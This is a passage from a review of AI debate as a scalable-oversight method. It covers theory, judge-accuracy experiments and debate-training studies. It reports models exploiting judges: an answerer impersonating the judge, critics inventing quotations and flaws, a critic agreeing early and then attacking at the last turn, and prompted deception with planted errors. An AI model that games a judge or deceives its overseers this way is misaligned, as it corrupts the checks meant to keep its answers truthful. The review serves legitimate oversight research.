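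Whether debate works then depends on how easily a single mistake can break the arguments people will want to check. A review of hundreds of studies may survive a mistake, but one can be enough to make a contract, a proof or security software fail. Doubly-efficient debate can handle the fragile cases when the whole argument is short enough to write out. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that are either small enough or robust enough.

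### Whether training would find honest play

A good strategy can exist even if training never reaches it. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) modeled the learning process in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. Two debaters face a series of yes-or-no questions. They know the set of possible judges but not which one they have. After each debate they learn only the verdict, never the correct answer.

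Lechner and colleagues first found that the usual goal of winning as often as possible can be too weak to teach anything. In the worst case, the first debater always has a right answer and an argument that nobody can refute, so the second debater loses every round whatever it does. Every strategy for the second debater is then equally good by this standard, including one that never makes an effective objection. In their example, which has a single question, the first debater starts with a wrong answer and a refutable argument a quarter of the time. If the second debater always gives the reply that lets the argument pass, the first debater keeps winning and never corrects itself, so on average at least a quarter of all answers are wrong. Penalizing the second debater only for rounds that it could have won fixed this, cutting the expected number of mistakes to at most 1.5, however long the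 series lasted.

Even with this better goal, debaters who oppose each other can do much worse than debaters who cooperate. In another constructed example, opposing debaters can be wrong half the time indefinitely, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. On most questions in that example, the first debater can't predict whether its argument will succeed, so it may lose half its debates even when it plays as well as possible. Guessing at random on the one question it could have learned therefore doesn't worsen its worst-case result.

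It's hard to see how a developer could use the cooperative version directly. The debaters aim to make as few mistakes as possible, but nobody tells them or the developer which answers were mistakes. Irving and colleagues had rejected a shared reward for the related reason that debaters could agree on falsehoods that sound consistent.

Wrong verdicts also do more damage in debate than wrong labels do in ordinary learning. A standard learner that sees answers, some of them wrong, can keep its mistakes close to the number of wrong answers it sees, plus a term that matters less and less over time. Lechner and colleagues built cases for debate in which the number of mistakes grows with the product of the number of wrong verdicts and the number of mistakes the debaters would make under a perfect judge. In a simpler case, cooperating debaters average fewer than 9 mistakes if the judge is always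 right, but at least 150 if about 100 verdicts are wrong.

These results are theorems about small artificial sets of judges. Lechner and colleagues didn't study obfuscated arguments or neural networks, and their examples where opposition fails don't show that it fails on typical tasks. But their results give less reason to infer that training with a protocol produces honest models just because honesty is the best strategy in that protocol.

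### What winning rewards when nobody can find the flaw

The effect on training depends on whether a debater can choose its answer. Suppose the loser of the challenged step loses the debate, and every argument has 100 steps that are hard to check. A debater that defends the truth wins every time, while one that presents a false argument with a single hidden flaw wins 99 percent of the time. If the false answer has even a slight advantage with the judge, such as agreeing with a common misconception, that can outweigh the one-point difference in win rate, and training will then favor the false answer.

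A debater assigned a false answer has a much stronger incentive to hide the flaw in its argument. If an ordinary lie, with a flaw that the opponent can find, wins 20 percent of the time, then learning to hide the flaw raises the debater's win rate to 99 percent.

The three protocols change these incentives. Doubly-efficient debate makes such arguments impossible to present by requiring debaters to write out every step, and the other two make fragile arguments lose or earn almost nothing. Ordinary recursive debate and free exchanges of arguments read by a judge lack this protection. In a free exchange, though, obfuscation may not be a liar's best choice. Barnes and Christiano found its usefulness less clear there, because a dishonest debater can also be vague, change the subject or misrepresent its opponent.

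Neither Barnes and Christiano nor the theoretical papers that followed report a trained model that builds obfuscated arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues take the human experiments as a sign that training could push models toward such arguments in some settings, but the debaters in those experiments were people trying to win. In a format with a single short critique, a model gets little practice at long branching arguments, and it may find an easier way to win first, as the DeepMind model did when it wrote approving remarks as if from a judge and an opponent. In theory, checking harder claims requires longer debates, which would also give a model more room to hide a flaw.

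## How often judges believe the false side in experiments

When one debater is assigned the true answer and the other a false one, a judge who is right in 84 percent of debates has believed the false side in the other 16 percent. Since the digit experiment described earlier, researchers have run debates in ordinary language, between people or between language models. None of the debaters in the experiments below had been trained by reinforcement learning to win a judge's vote, so the results show how well judges resist false arguments before such training.

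### Debates about a story the judge can't read

Most early experiments used QuALITY, a set of hard reading-comprehension questions about long passages. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues held one- or two-turn debates on these questions, with people as both debaters and judges. Kenton and colleagues reviewed this work in their 2024 study of weak judges and reported that the debates did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy.

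Michael and colleagues got a better result in 2023 with longer debates about science-fiction stories. Most of their debaters came from New York University's debate team. The judge read only the debaters' arguments and short quotes from the story that the software marked as genuine. Judges started out close to 50-50 between two answers and chose the right one 84 percent of the time after a debate and 74 percent after a consultancy. Consultants who defended the wrong answer deceived their judges 40 percent of the time.

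When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate had no advantage over consultancy. Judges were right 78 percent of the time with debate and 80 percent with consultancy. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges at the time. They were right 87 percent of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, and only 74 percent when it defended the right one.

Michael and colleagues also reviewed the human debates that the judges got wrong. In 46 percent of them, the honest debater had left out important evidence, and in 38 percent the judge had overlooked a clear argument. In a third, the judge had ended the debate after one round or right after changing sides, so nobody could answer the argument that decided it. Better debaters and more patient judges could avoid many of these mistakes. But Michael and colleagues acknowledge that there may be winning lies that no dishonest debater thought of,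 which wouldn't appear in the transcripts.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as debaters on the same kind of question. People who saw only the question and two answers were right 60 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent after a consultancy and 88 percent after a debate. Language-model judges were right 48 percent of the time with only the question and answers, 54 percent after a consultancy and 76 percent after a debate.

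Khan and colleagues then made the debaters more persuasive without training them. A debater wrote up to 16 versions of each argument, and another model picked the one the judge would probably find most convincing. In debates, this selection helped the right side more than the wrong side, and the judges became more accurate. In consultancies, where no opponent could reply, it helped the wrong side more, and the judges became less accurate. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models had already learned through RLHF to argue well for correct answers, so selection had more room to improve their arguments for incorrect ones. The difference between debates and consultancies is the best evidence for debate among the early experiments.

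The result depends on the verified quotes. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, the lying debater could make up a version of the story, and the judge would have no way to tell.

### What hiding the story does to the results

A judge who can't read the story knows almost nothing about it, so any reliable evidence helps a lot. Both debaters can read the story and neither can fake a quote from it, so the debate mainly tests whether two well-informed opponents will bring out the right passages. Real oversight can work this way, as when an overseer has to check a claim against documents they have no time to read. But this setup leaves out the harder case, in which the judge has all the evidence and can't follow the reasoning.

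In 2024, Kenton and colleagues compared the two situations on nine tasks, using Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and four models of equal or lower ability as judges. On three of the tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. On the others, which included math, logic, science and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw.

When judges could not see the article, all but the weakest did better after a debate than alone, but every judge did best when it could read the article. When nothing was hidden from them, the benefit of debate mostly disappeared. On the text-only tasks, debate gave GPT-3.5 a small advantage over answering alone and Gemini 1.0 Pro no significant one. Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse judging debates between copies of itself than answering alone. More persuasive debaters made judges only slightly more accurate, and choosing the best of four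 arguments made no significant difference.

Kenton and colleagues found a clearer benefit when the debater chose its own answer. After an open consultancy, judges were about equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. In open debate, they rejected wrong choices much more often, but they also rejected some right ones. An invented example shows what this trade could look like. Suppose the model chooses correctly in 84 of 100 cases:

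| | Right answers accepted (of 84) | Wrong answers accepted (of 16) | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open consultancy | 76 | 13 | 79% |
| Open debate | 67 | 6 | 77% |

Debate makes this judge slightly less accurate than consultancy does, but it halves the number of wrong answers that would earn a reward, so it might be the better choice for training.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

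Elasky and colleagues also hid no information from the judge, but used harder problems and newer models. One model answered a problem, a critic (a copy of the same model) said whether it agreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. Tests or a stored solution determined whether each answer was actually correct.

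They measured the judges with macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognizing correct answers and recognizing incorrect ones, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. They also sampled the judges' correct verdicts and recorded how often the judge had done its own checking:

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy | Judge did its own checking, consultancy | Judge did its own checking, debate |
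|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

Where debate helped, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and the judge tested the critic's objection. For example, a critic might point out an input that breaks the program, and the judge would work through that input. In the two pairs where debate didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge. The judge also stopped checking once it had a critic, and instead summarized the critic's opinion as evidence.

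In the successful pairs, the critic reduced the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, without making the judge reject many more right ones. But the judge's accuracy was within about 3 points of its critic's, and the critic's own mistakes were mostly approvals of wrong answers. If the critic approves a wrong answer, the judge is therefore likely to accept it too. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues say. The gain on the code task also fell from 14 points to 7.3 with a simpler prompt.

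Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. In the successful pairs, adding rebuttals changed the verdict in only 1 to 6 percent of cases, and the 2024 study at DeepMind also found no significant difference between one turn and three. These experiments are good evidence that an independent check helps, but they provide little evidence on whether a lie gets harder to maintain under repeated questioning, which the theory of debate predicts.

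Elasky and colleagues also summarize a 2025 study by Joshua Engels and colleagues, *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, which measured how oversight changes as the overseen system gets stronger. It used four games: debate, the party game Mafia, a game about hidden backdoors in code, and a wargame. The study measured differences in skill with Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead means winning about ten games in eleven. At the same Elo gap, debate had the highest success rate for nested oversight, in which trusted models oversee stronger models that then help oversee still stronger ones. But the success rate fell in every game as the overseen system grew stronger, so a developer can't infer from debate's lead whether it will work well enough for a much stronger system.

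### People who changed their minds

Carro, Mester and colleagues (October 2026) asked in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* whether debate can correct a belief that the judge already holds. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten developments in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft and images of black holes. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement over three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. The debaters had no private documents and no tool for verifying quotes. The human judges weren't experts and were told not to look anything up.

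In one debate, the true statement was that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and so held back an existing market. The debater defending it cited Concorde, which carried paying passengers. The other debater replied that the government had only concluded from research that such flights weren't viable, and that "you cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." A reader who had never heard of Concorde had to choose between two confident accounts.

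Each person chose a statement before and after reading one debate or questioning one consultant. Converting the published percentages back to numbers of people gives:

| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right beforehand | 38 | 41 |
| Changed from the false statement to the true one | 19 | 16 |
| Changed from the true statement to the false one | 4 | 18 |
| Right afterwards | 53 | 39 |

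Debate corrected almost five people for each one it misled, while consultancy misled slightly more people than it corrected. Consultancy also raised average confidence the most, from 57 to 73 out of 100, although accuracy didn't improve. The evidence that debate leaves people better informed than consultancy is weaker, because the debate group started out less accurate. The two groups' final accuracy differed by 9 percentage points, which could easily happen by chance with so few people.

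Debate raised accuracy from 41 to 58 percent, but 39 of the 92 people still chose the false statement afterwards, and 35 of those had also chosen it before the debate. Accuracy was much lower among the 45 people who held a false general belief about the topic, such as that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Nine of them chose the true statement before the debate and 20 did afterwards, which is still less than half.

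Groups did a little better than individuals. Carro and colleagues sorted the individual answers into groups of three people who had read the same debate and took a vote weighted by confidence. The groups' accuracy rose from 46 percent before the debate to 65 percent after it. Having people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy further.

### Models judging the same debates

The model judges did not improve as the people did, but the comparison is harder to interpret than the paper's title suggests because most of the models already had the relevant facts. GPT-5.2 was right 85 percent of the time before the debate, which was already far above the people's score after it, and rose to 90 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 percent to 79, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Three other commercial models barely changed. The small open model Gemma-3-4B fell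 from 72 percent to 48, which is no better than guessing.

Carro and colleagues gave AI judges beliefs by writing them into the models' instructions, assigning each model the true general belief in half the trials and the false one in the other half. With the false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13 percent of the time before the debate and 8 percent after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4 percent to 20 percent. But the instructions told the judge both to answer from the assigned point of view and to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that a model that stuck to the false statement may have been playing its assigned role. The results may therefore not apply to people who read a debate with a mistaken belief of their own.

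Larger panels of models didn't reliably help. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges who were right but in the minority gave up the correct answer during discussion 16.5 percent of the time, while judges who were wrong and in the minority adopted it only 8.6 percent of the time. When the panel mixed different models with different personas, the pattern reversed, with rates of 11.1 and 27.8 percent. A developer who runs many copies of one judge therefore gets less protection than the number of votes suggests, and in a training run, a trick that works on one copy will probably work on the rest.

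### Arguing against one's own belief

All these experiments count a debater as lying when it defends the wrong answer. But lying can also mean arguing for something one believes to be false, and a model may not "believe" the answer that a data set marks as correct. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested lying in this second sense. It used questions without agreed answers, mostly moral dilemmas, and counted a position as a model's belief if the model took it consistently across repeated and reworded versions of the question. All four debater models took consistent positions on 145 of the 300 questions.

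The models won more debates when they argued for their own positions. Carro and colleagues read this as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But when GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments by the same model, without knowing which argument matched the model's belief, it preferred the ones against that belief. GPT-5 rated these arguments clearer and more relevant, and they also cited more evidence and attacked the other side more. Carro and colleagues suggest that, as with people, arguing against a belief may take more effort and produce a more elaborate case.

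The judge's own opinions could explain why the models won more often with their own positions. The only judge was a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the debaters spoke simultaneously, it picked the same side of a question in about 85 percent of its verdicts, whichever debater argued for it. If Haiku shared many of the debaters' opinions, as models trained in similar ways may well do, the debaters would win more often with their own positions even if they argued for them no better. No person judged any of the debates, so the study is weak evidence either way about whether people can detect insincere arguments. It does show that a model arguing against its own position can write an argument that looks better than its sincere one.

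Irving and colleagues let debaters choose their own answers so that nobody would have to lie. Carro and colleagues asked each model which side it wanted to defend and described a judge whose outlook conflicted with the model's own position. The models often switched to the side this judge would favor, but rarely switched when no judge was described. So a debater that can choose its side may still defend one it doesn't believe if it knows what the judge wants to hear.

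### Why the false side keeps winning as accuracy rises

Judge accuracy is an average over many different arguments, so it can rise while one kind of deception works as well as ever. Suppose that dishonest debaters use ten kinds of argument equally often, and that a judge falls for each of nine kinds 15 percent of the time and for the tenth 75 percent of the time. The false side wins 21 percent of debates. If better quotes and stronger opponents then cut the success rate of the first nine kinds to 5 percent but don't affect the tenth, the false side wins 12 percent. The judge's accuracy has risen from 79 to 88 percent, the figure that Khan and colleagues reported for human judges, but a debater that learned to use only the tenth kind would still win 75 percent of the time.

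These numbers are invented, and the experiment with persuasive debaters gives some evidence that dangerous arguments are less common than this. If one argument in ten were dangerous, about 81 percent of sets of 16 would contain at least one, and the selection step would often have picked it. Instead, the judges became more accurate. But if only one argument in a thousand were dangerous, less than 2 percent of sets would contain one, and the experiment would probably have missed it. Reinforcement learning tries far more than 16 arguments, so it could still find one that rare.

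Relying only on confident verdicts helps up to a point. When Khan and colleagues excluded human verdicts given with less than 75 percent confidence, they kept 65 percent of the questions, and accuracy on those was 94 percent. In the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, judges who were at least 95 percent sure were right only 88 percent of the time. In the October 2026 study, people who reported a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 after a debate were right 75 percent of the time. If a developer declined to reward any answer that left the judge unsure, the false answers that still earned a reward would be those that had completely convinced the judge.

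## What training to win taught debaters and critics

Debaters trained to win a judge's verdict may argue differently from the untrained ones in the experiments above. Few groups have run such training and published what the models learned. In 2023 Anthropic trained models to debate, but the judges did not become significantly more accurate.

### Debaters trained on assigned answers

A year later, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported the first gain. Arnesen, Rein and Michael used the QuALITY reading questions, again with a hidden story and assigned answers. They started from an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, a small model even then, and first trained it to imitate transcripts of earlier debates between people and between copies of GPT-4.

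Next, Arnesen and colleagues used a variant of direct preference optimization, which gives a model pairs of responses and makes it more likely to write the better one. On each of its turns, the debater in training wrote two speeches for the same side, and the debate continued from each. The judge's confidence at the end determined which speech was better and by how much. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, which they had first trained on human verdicts. Without that training, it sided with consultants 72 percent of the time, even though half of them were defending wrong answers.

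The debater won 31 percent of its matches against other versions of itself before this training and 67 percent afterwards. The judge also became 4 percentage points more accurate on 433 test questions, although the training did not reward the debaters for helping it. Similar training raised the share of verdicts that consultants won from 36 percent to about half, but the judge became no more accurate.

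During training, the debaters came to quote almost twice as many words from the story. The consultants came to quote fewer, though this trend was noisy, and 98 percent of what they quoted in their second speech had already appeared in their first. Arnesen and colleagues also showed the arguments to GPT-4o, which had played no part in the training. Debaters who did well with the judge used in training also did well with GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98), but for consultants the correlation was only 0.51. The consultants had probably learned some tricks that worked only on the judge they trained with.

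Replies seem to have contributed little to debate's advantage, as a comparison of four ways to inform the judge suggests:

| What the judge read | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants for opposite answers, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| Two consultants for opposite answers, read together | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Most of the 9-point gain came from hearing both sides, and only the last 2 points came from letting the speakers respond to each other. The judge did equally well on one-turn debates, in which nobody could reply. The trained debaters produced what looked like refutation. In one sample transcript, each accuses the other of misinterpreting a character's words, but a judge who can't read the story has little basis for judging who is right.

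When a debater is assigned a side, training can't make it more truthful, because it doesn't choose which answer to defend. Training improved the debater's arguments for both right and wrong answers, and slightly more for the right ones. Averaged over training, the judge still chose the wrong answer in about 23 percent of debates.

### Training one model to answer and to criticize

In the August 2026 study at Google DeepMind, the answerer chose its own answer, so training could make it more or less truthful. Kenton and colleagues used the set-up and rewards described earlier, with one model in both roles and a frozen, weaker judge. Working alone, the judge model solved about 66 percent of the math problems. The answerer started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so the judge was then overseeing a model better at the task than it was.

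For reference, the researchers also trained a model directly on the correct answers, which gives a rough ceiling for what a judge's verdicts could achieve:

| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdict, no opponent | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge's verdict after a critic's reply | 4 | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 1 | 77.3% |

Debate closed 2.1 points of the 4.7-point gap, or about 45 percent, though that percentage is rough because the ceiling comes from one run. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.9 percent probability that debate's peak was really higher than the baseline's, but they say this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

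They consider the period after the peak more important. Accuracy fell once an unopposed answerer learned to exploit the judge, but it stayed close to its peak when there was a critic. A developer with no correct answers to check against can't tell when accuracy has peaked and stop training there, so a method that holds its accuracy is more useful than the 2 points suggest.

Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient. It is 1 when the judge's verdicts match the correct answers perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated, even if the judge is often right because most answers are correct. This score fell steadily without an opponent but stayed stable for much longer with a critic.

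The comparison is harder to interpret because the runs were trained differently. To keep two-player training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate (how much the model changes at each step) to a quarter, and only half of each batch trained the answerer. Slower learning would also delay any exploitation of the judge. But it probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the answerer seems to have stopped improving well before the end. When Kenton and colleagues matched each version of a player against slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent, they found that the answerer improved until about 40 percent of the way through training and the critic until about 25 percent. After that, the win rates were fairly steady. They saw no clear sign of the cycles of lost and relearned skill that Irving and colleagues had worried about.

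### What the two roles learned

Without a critic, the answerer had impersonated the judge or its opponent, its most blatant way of misleading the judge. It did not do this late in debate training, though it still took mathematical shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. Its answers also became correct more often.

The critic changed in the other direction. Its usual prompt included the line "Your primary duty is to the truth, not to winning at any cost," and early in training it often confirmed correct solutions. By late training it rarely conceded, as the earlier calculation about bluffing predicts. In one run, the researchers instead told the critic never to suggest that a solution was correct, but the critics behaved the same way under both prompts.

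The critic learned two main kinds of attack. Some objections pointed to steps that the answerer had skipped or failed to justify, and these convinced the judge. Others were quibbles about the wording of the problem, such as whether the numbers should be real or complex. The quibbles rarely won a majority of the eight votes, but swaying even one vote earned the critic a reward of 0.125.

In one published debate, the critic found a real error. The problem asks for the smallest possible product of two sums, *x*/*y* + *y*/*z* + *z*/*x* and *y*/*x* + *z*/*y* + *x*/*z*, when *x*, *y* and *z* are positive and the two sums add up to 8. The answerer calculated a lower limit for the first sum, assumed that some *x*, *y* and *z* would reach it, and got about 15.86. The critic objected, in fewer than 100 words, that no positive numbers reach that limit. The judge checked this and voted against the answer.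 The true minimum is about 15.97.

In another debate, the answerer correctly solved a problem about logarithms and separately checked a special case. The critic called this contradictory and declared the solution wrong. The judge worked through the algebra and rejected the objection. The critic had introduced this invented flaw with a phrase from its prompt, "the single, outcome-changing error." It had used the same phrase for the real flaw, so the judge could tell the two apart only by doing the mathematics.

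### Word limits and a final reply

The critic's attacks stayed harmless only under restrictions. In the preliminary runs, the critic took over the game by writing longer and longer arguments, which the judge tended to favor. Kenton and colleagues then limited it to 50, 100 or 150 words, both by instruction and by deducting reward in proportion to any excess. Accuracy was similar under all three limits, but at 150 words the critic became more aggressive, used bold text and emphatic language, and sometimes dominated the game.

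Kenton and colleagues conclude that, with current models and rules, debate training will produce a critic that exploits the judge unless developers restrict the players. However, a critic limited to 100 words may not be able to explain a subtle error. The researchers would prefer a stronger judge or better rules that let the critic write more, but they have not yet found a safe way to do this.

They also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words, so that it probably couldn't solve the problems itself. Against this judge, the critic relied mainly on bluffs. It made up quotations from the answerer's solution, falsely claimed that the answerer had misread the problem, and put its accusations in bold and capital letters. Its valid objections were mostly about copying mistakes. The judge was easily swayed, and its verdicts were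 much less reliable than the usual judge's in the same format.

With the weakened judge, a single critique did better than no critic, and the three-turn format, which gives the answerer a final reply, did better still. The reply brought accuracy nearly up to the level reached with the usual judge and one critique. With the usual judge, the reply made no difference in preliminary runs, since the judge was already doing well.

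The answerer filled its final reply with bold text, capital letters and accusations against the critic, while its opening solutions and the judge's attention to mathematical detail improved. So the added turn protected the answers but also gave the model more practice at aggressive persuasion, now as both answerer and critic.

### Instructing the players to mislead

Kenton and colleagues tested whether the incentives could overcome a prompt telling the answerer to deceive the judge. The prompt told it to solve the problem correctly in its private reasoning, plan a subtle error that would change the final answer, and then present the wrong solution as sincere. At first it complied, often clumsily, by jumping to conclusions that its own working didn't support. In some cases it revealed the deception in text the judge could read, with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer."

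The answerer's accuracy began far below normal and then recovered to about the usual peak, because the model learned to ignore the instruction. The recovery took about 20 percent of training in the runs without an opponent. It happened both with and without a critic, so it can't be credited to debate. Kenton and colleagues think solving the problem was an easier way to win than following the prompt. Later in the runs without an opponent, however, the answerer found that exploiting the judge was easier still. The judge was harder to exploit when there was a critic.

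The result was different for a critic whose prompt told it to make the judge reach the wrong verdict every time, by defending wrong solutions and inventing flaws in right ones. Against the weakened judge, this critic kept inventing arithmetic errors throughout training, and the judge kept believing it. This fits the reward scheme, which gives a critic more reward when the judge rejects a right answer. The answerer's accuracy still improved about as much as it did against an ordinary critic.

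Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test. A model following an instruction to deceive loses nothing by stopping when deception no longer works, but one that learned to deceive in earlier training might continue. They leave that case to future work.

### Rewarding a critic for the truth

The critic may have attacked right answers because it couldn't tell which answers were right. To test this, Kenton and colleagues froze the answerer and trained only the critic, using the correct answers. In one of two versions, the critic acted as the judge and earned reward for classifying solutions correctly. It learned to do this reasonably well, including on problems it hadn't seen in training. So the model can recognize many right answers, and its attacks in the main experiment were probably due more to the reward than to ignorance.

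In the other version, the critic earned reward only if it led the frozen judge to the correct verdict, so it had to confirm right solutions and refute wrong ones. It improved only slowly. Kenton and colleagues didn't investigate the cause, but they suggest that the judge's votes may be too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may change its initial verdict too rarely.

The judge's instructions may add to the difficulty. The judge has to decide whether the final answer is right, and an answer can be right despite a faulty step. So even after the critic exposes a flaw, the judge may need to work out the correct answer itself, which is much harder than checking one step. The theory of debate assumes the judge only has to check the step.

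If this result holds up, an honest critic may not be able to help a weak judge much, even when it knows the truth and has every incentive to share it. That would also explain why debate's accuracy leveled off below the ceiling, although Kenton and colleagues don't claim to know why it did.

### A critic that attacked every solution

At about the same time, a smaller group trained debaters in a similar format and got a more worrying result (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026, *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*). They used a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters as answerer and critic, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as judge. The questions came from the two hardest levels of MATH, a widely used set of competition problems. The critic spoke last in both the two-turn and four-turn formats.

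The answerer's accuracy rose throughout training. With the small judge, both debate formats did better than training without a critic and worse than training on the correct answers, as Wells and colleagues had expected. When they used the Qwen model itself as judge, the curves were too close to tell apart, probably because that judge could classify the solutions almost perfectly at the start.

However, the judge's verdicts got worse. In the four-turn format with the small judge, they matched the correct answers far less often after the first 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more right answers. The critic had learned to call every solution incomplete or inadequate, in harsh, emotional language. In the four-turn debates it also learned what Wells and colleagues call a "back-stab", in which it agreed with the solution in its first turn and then declared it incorrect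 in its last, when the answerer could no longer respond. The stronger judge's verdicts also got worse, but later and less severely.

The answerer kept improving even while the judge turned down its right answers because training compares solutions with each other. Wells and colleagues sampled eight debates per question and scored each solution by how far its reward was above or below the average of the eight. Suppose four of the eight solutions are right, and the critic has led the judge to accept only 10 percent of right solutions and 2 percent of wrong ones. The average is 6 percent, so right solutions score 4 points above it and wrong ones 4 points below, and training still favors right solutions. If the judge accepted 90 percent of right solutions and 20 percent of wrong ones, the margin would be 35 points. The critic had weakened the training signal without reversing it. If it had persuaded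 the judge to reject everything, the answerer would have had nothing to learn from.

Wells and colleagues present the gain in accuracy as early evidence that the method can work. Each result comes from a single run on a single data set, and they spent more effort on the prompts for debate than on those for the version without a critic. They also included a note about seeking the truth in the debaters' prompts and didn't test what happens without it. They think the critic's behavior may be the more important finding. They expect it with other models and tasks too, because the rules reward the critic only for rejections and give it the last word.

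Like Irving and colleagues, they suggest a penalty for exposed falsehoods. Another option is for both sides to submit their final statements simultaneously. They don't know whether such changes would make the game robust or whether subtler tricks would keep replacing the old ones.

### Why one judge held up and the other didn't

In both studies the answers improved and the critic learned to attack right answers. What differed was how often the judge believed the critic:

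| Training run | Limit on the critic | Who spoke last | Effect on the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, usual judge | 50 to 150 words | Critic | Verdicts stayed stable for much longer than without a critic |
| DeepMind, usual judge, preliminary runs | None | Critic | Critic won on almost every problem |
| DeepMind, weakened judge | Word limit | Critic | Bluffs often succeeded |
| DeepMind, weakened judge | Word limit | Answerer | Verdicts worsened slowly, from a lower starting point |
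| Wells and colleagues, small judge | 768 tokens (several hundred words) | Critic | Judge rejected more and more right answers |
| Wells and colleagues, stronger judge | 768 tokens | Critic | The same, but later and less severely |

The evidence is best for critique length, because DeepMind varied it in preliminary runs while keeping the same judge. Wells and colleagues let their critic write several times as much as DeepMind's could.

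The strength of the judge matters too. DeepMind's critic invented quotations when it faced a judge that couldn't reason privately, and the results then looked much more like those of Wells and colleagues. Similarly, Elasky and colleagues found that untrained critics helped only judges that checked their claims. But a strong judge isn't enough, since Wells and colleagues saw the same behavior when the judge was as capable as the debaters.

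The third difference, which Kenton and colleagues emphasize, is how well the models performed before training. Theirs solved roughly two thirds of its problems, while the Qwen model had largely mastered its easier data set. They think this is why Wells and colleagues had to handicap the Qwen model by limiting how long it could reason. The explanation is reasonable, given the earlier calculation about bluffing against an accurate answerer, but neither group tested it by varying the difficulty of the problems.

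The studies also differ in what happened without a critic. DeepMind's answerer eventually fooled its judge so often that accuracy fell, while accuracy kept rising in the shorter and smaller runs by Wells and colleagues. DeepMind's critic protected the judge from an answerer that was already exploiting it, whereas the critic in the other study was itself the main threat to the judge's accuracy.

### Whether the critic needs training at all

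If a trained critic learns to bluff, developers might do better with one that follows instructions and never learns from the verdicts. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), by Gould, Martin and colleagues, tested this without training any models, selecting from many samples as a cheap substitute. For each of 28 problems in coding, formal mathematical proofs and visual puzzles, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, at a cost of about $500 per problem. A weaker model acted as judge, reading each combination and estimating the probability that the solution was right. The researchers could then calculate what would happen if the answerer always submitted, say, the solution the judge rated highest out of ten, while the critic submitted the most damaging of ten critiques.

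Selecting solutions only for the judge's approval lowered accuracy on the coding problems, even as the judge approved more solutions, but raised it by 20 points on the visual puzzles. Adding an ordinary critique reduced this mismatch between approval and accuracy on code and on formal proofs. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on code and puzzles but lowered it on proofs, even as the answerer became more convincing.

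The gain from choosing the most damaging of ten critiques, rather than using one ordinary critique, was within the margin of error. In a follow-up posted as a comment, averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques helped a lot, while picking the harshest one helped noticeably only on code with a rebuttal. So in these experiments, the presence of a critic made the answers more accurate, and the extra competition made critiques better at lowering the judge's score but not clearly more useful.

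This appears to contradict DeepMind's preliminary runs, in which a frozen critic did no better than no critic. Kenton and colleagues concluded that the two players have to learn together, but they give few details of those runs. Both findings could still be right, because training puts more pressure on the critic than selection does. Picking the best of ten or twenty solutions can only turn up arguments that the model already writes fairly often. Over thousands of training attempts, an answerer could find an argument that a fixed critic never rebuts and then use it on every problem, as DeepMind's answerer did when it impersonated its judge. Researchers at Arcadia Alignment say that their method can't detect such universal tricks, and that a trained critic may become useful only once the answerer has learned to beat an untrained one. With 28 problems, they also couldn't have detected a small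 benefit.

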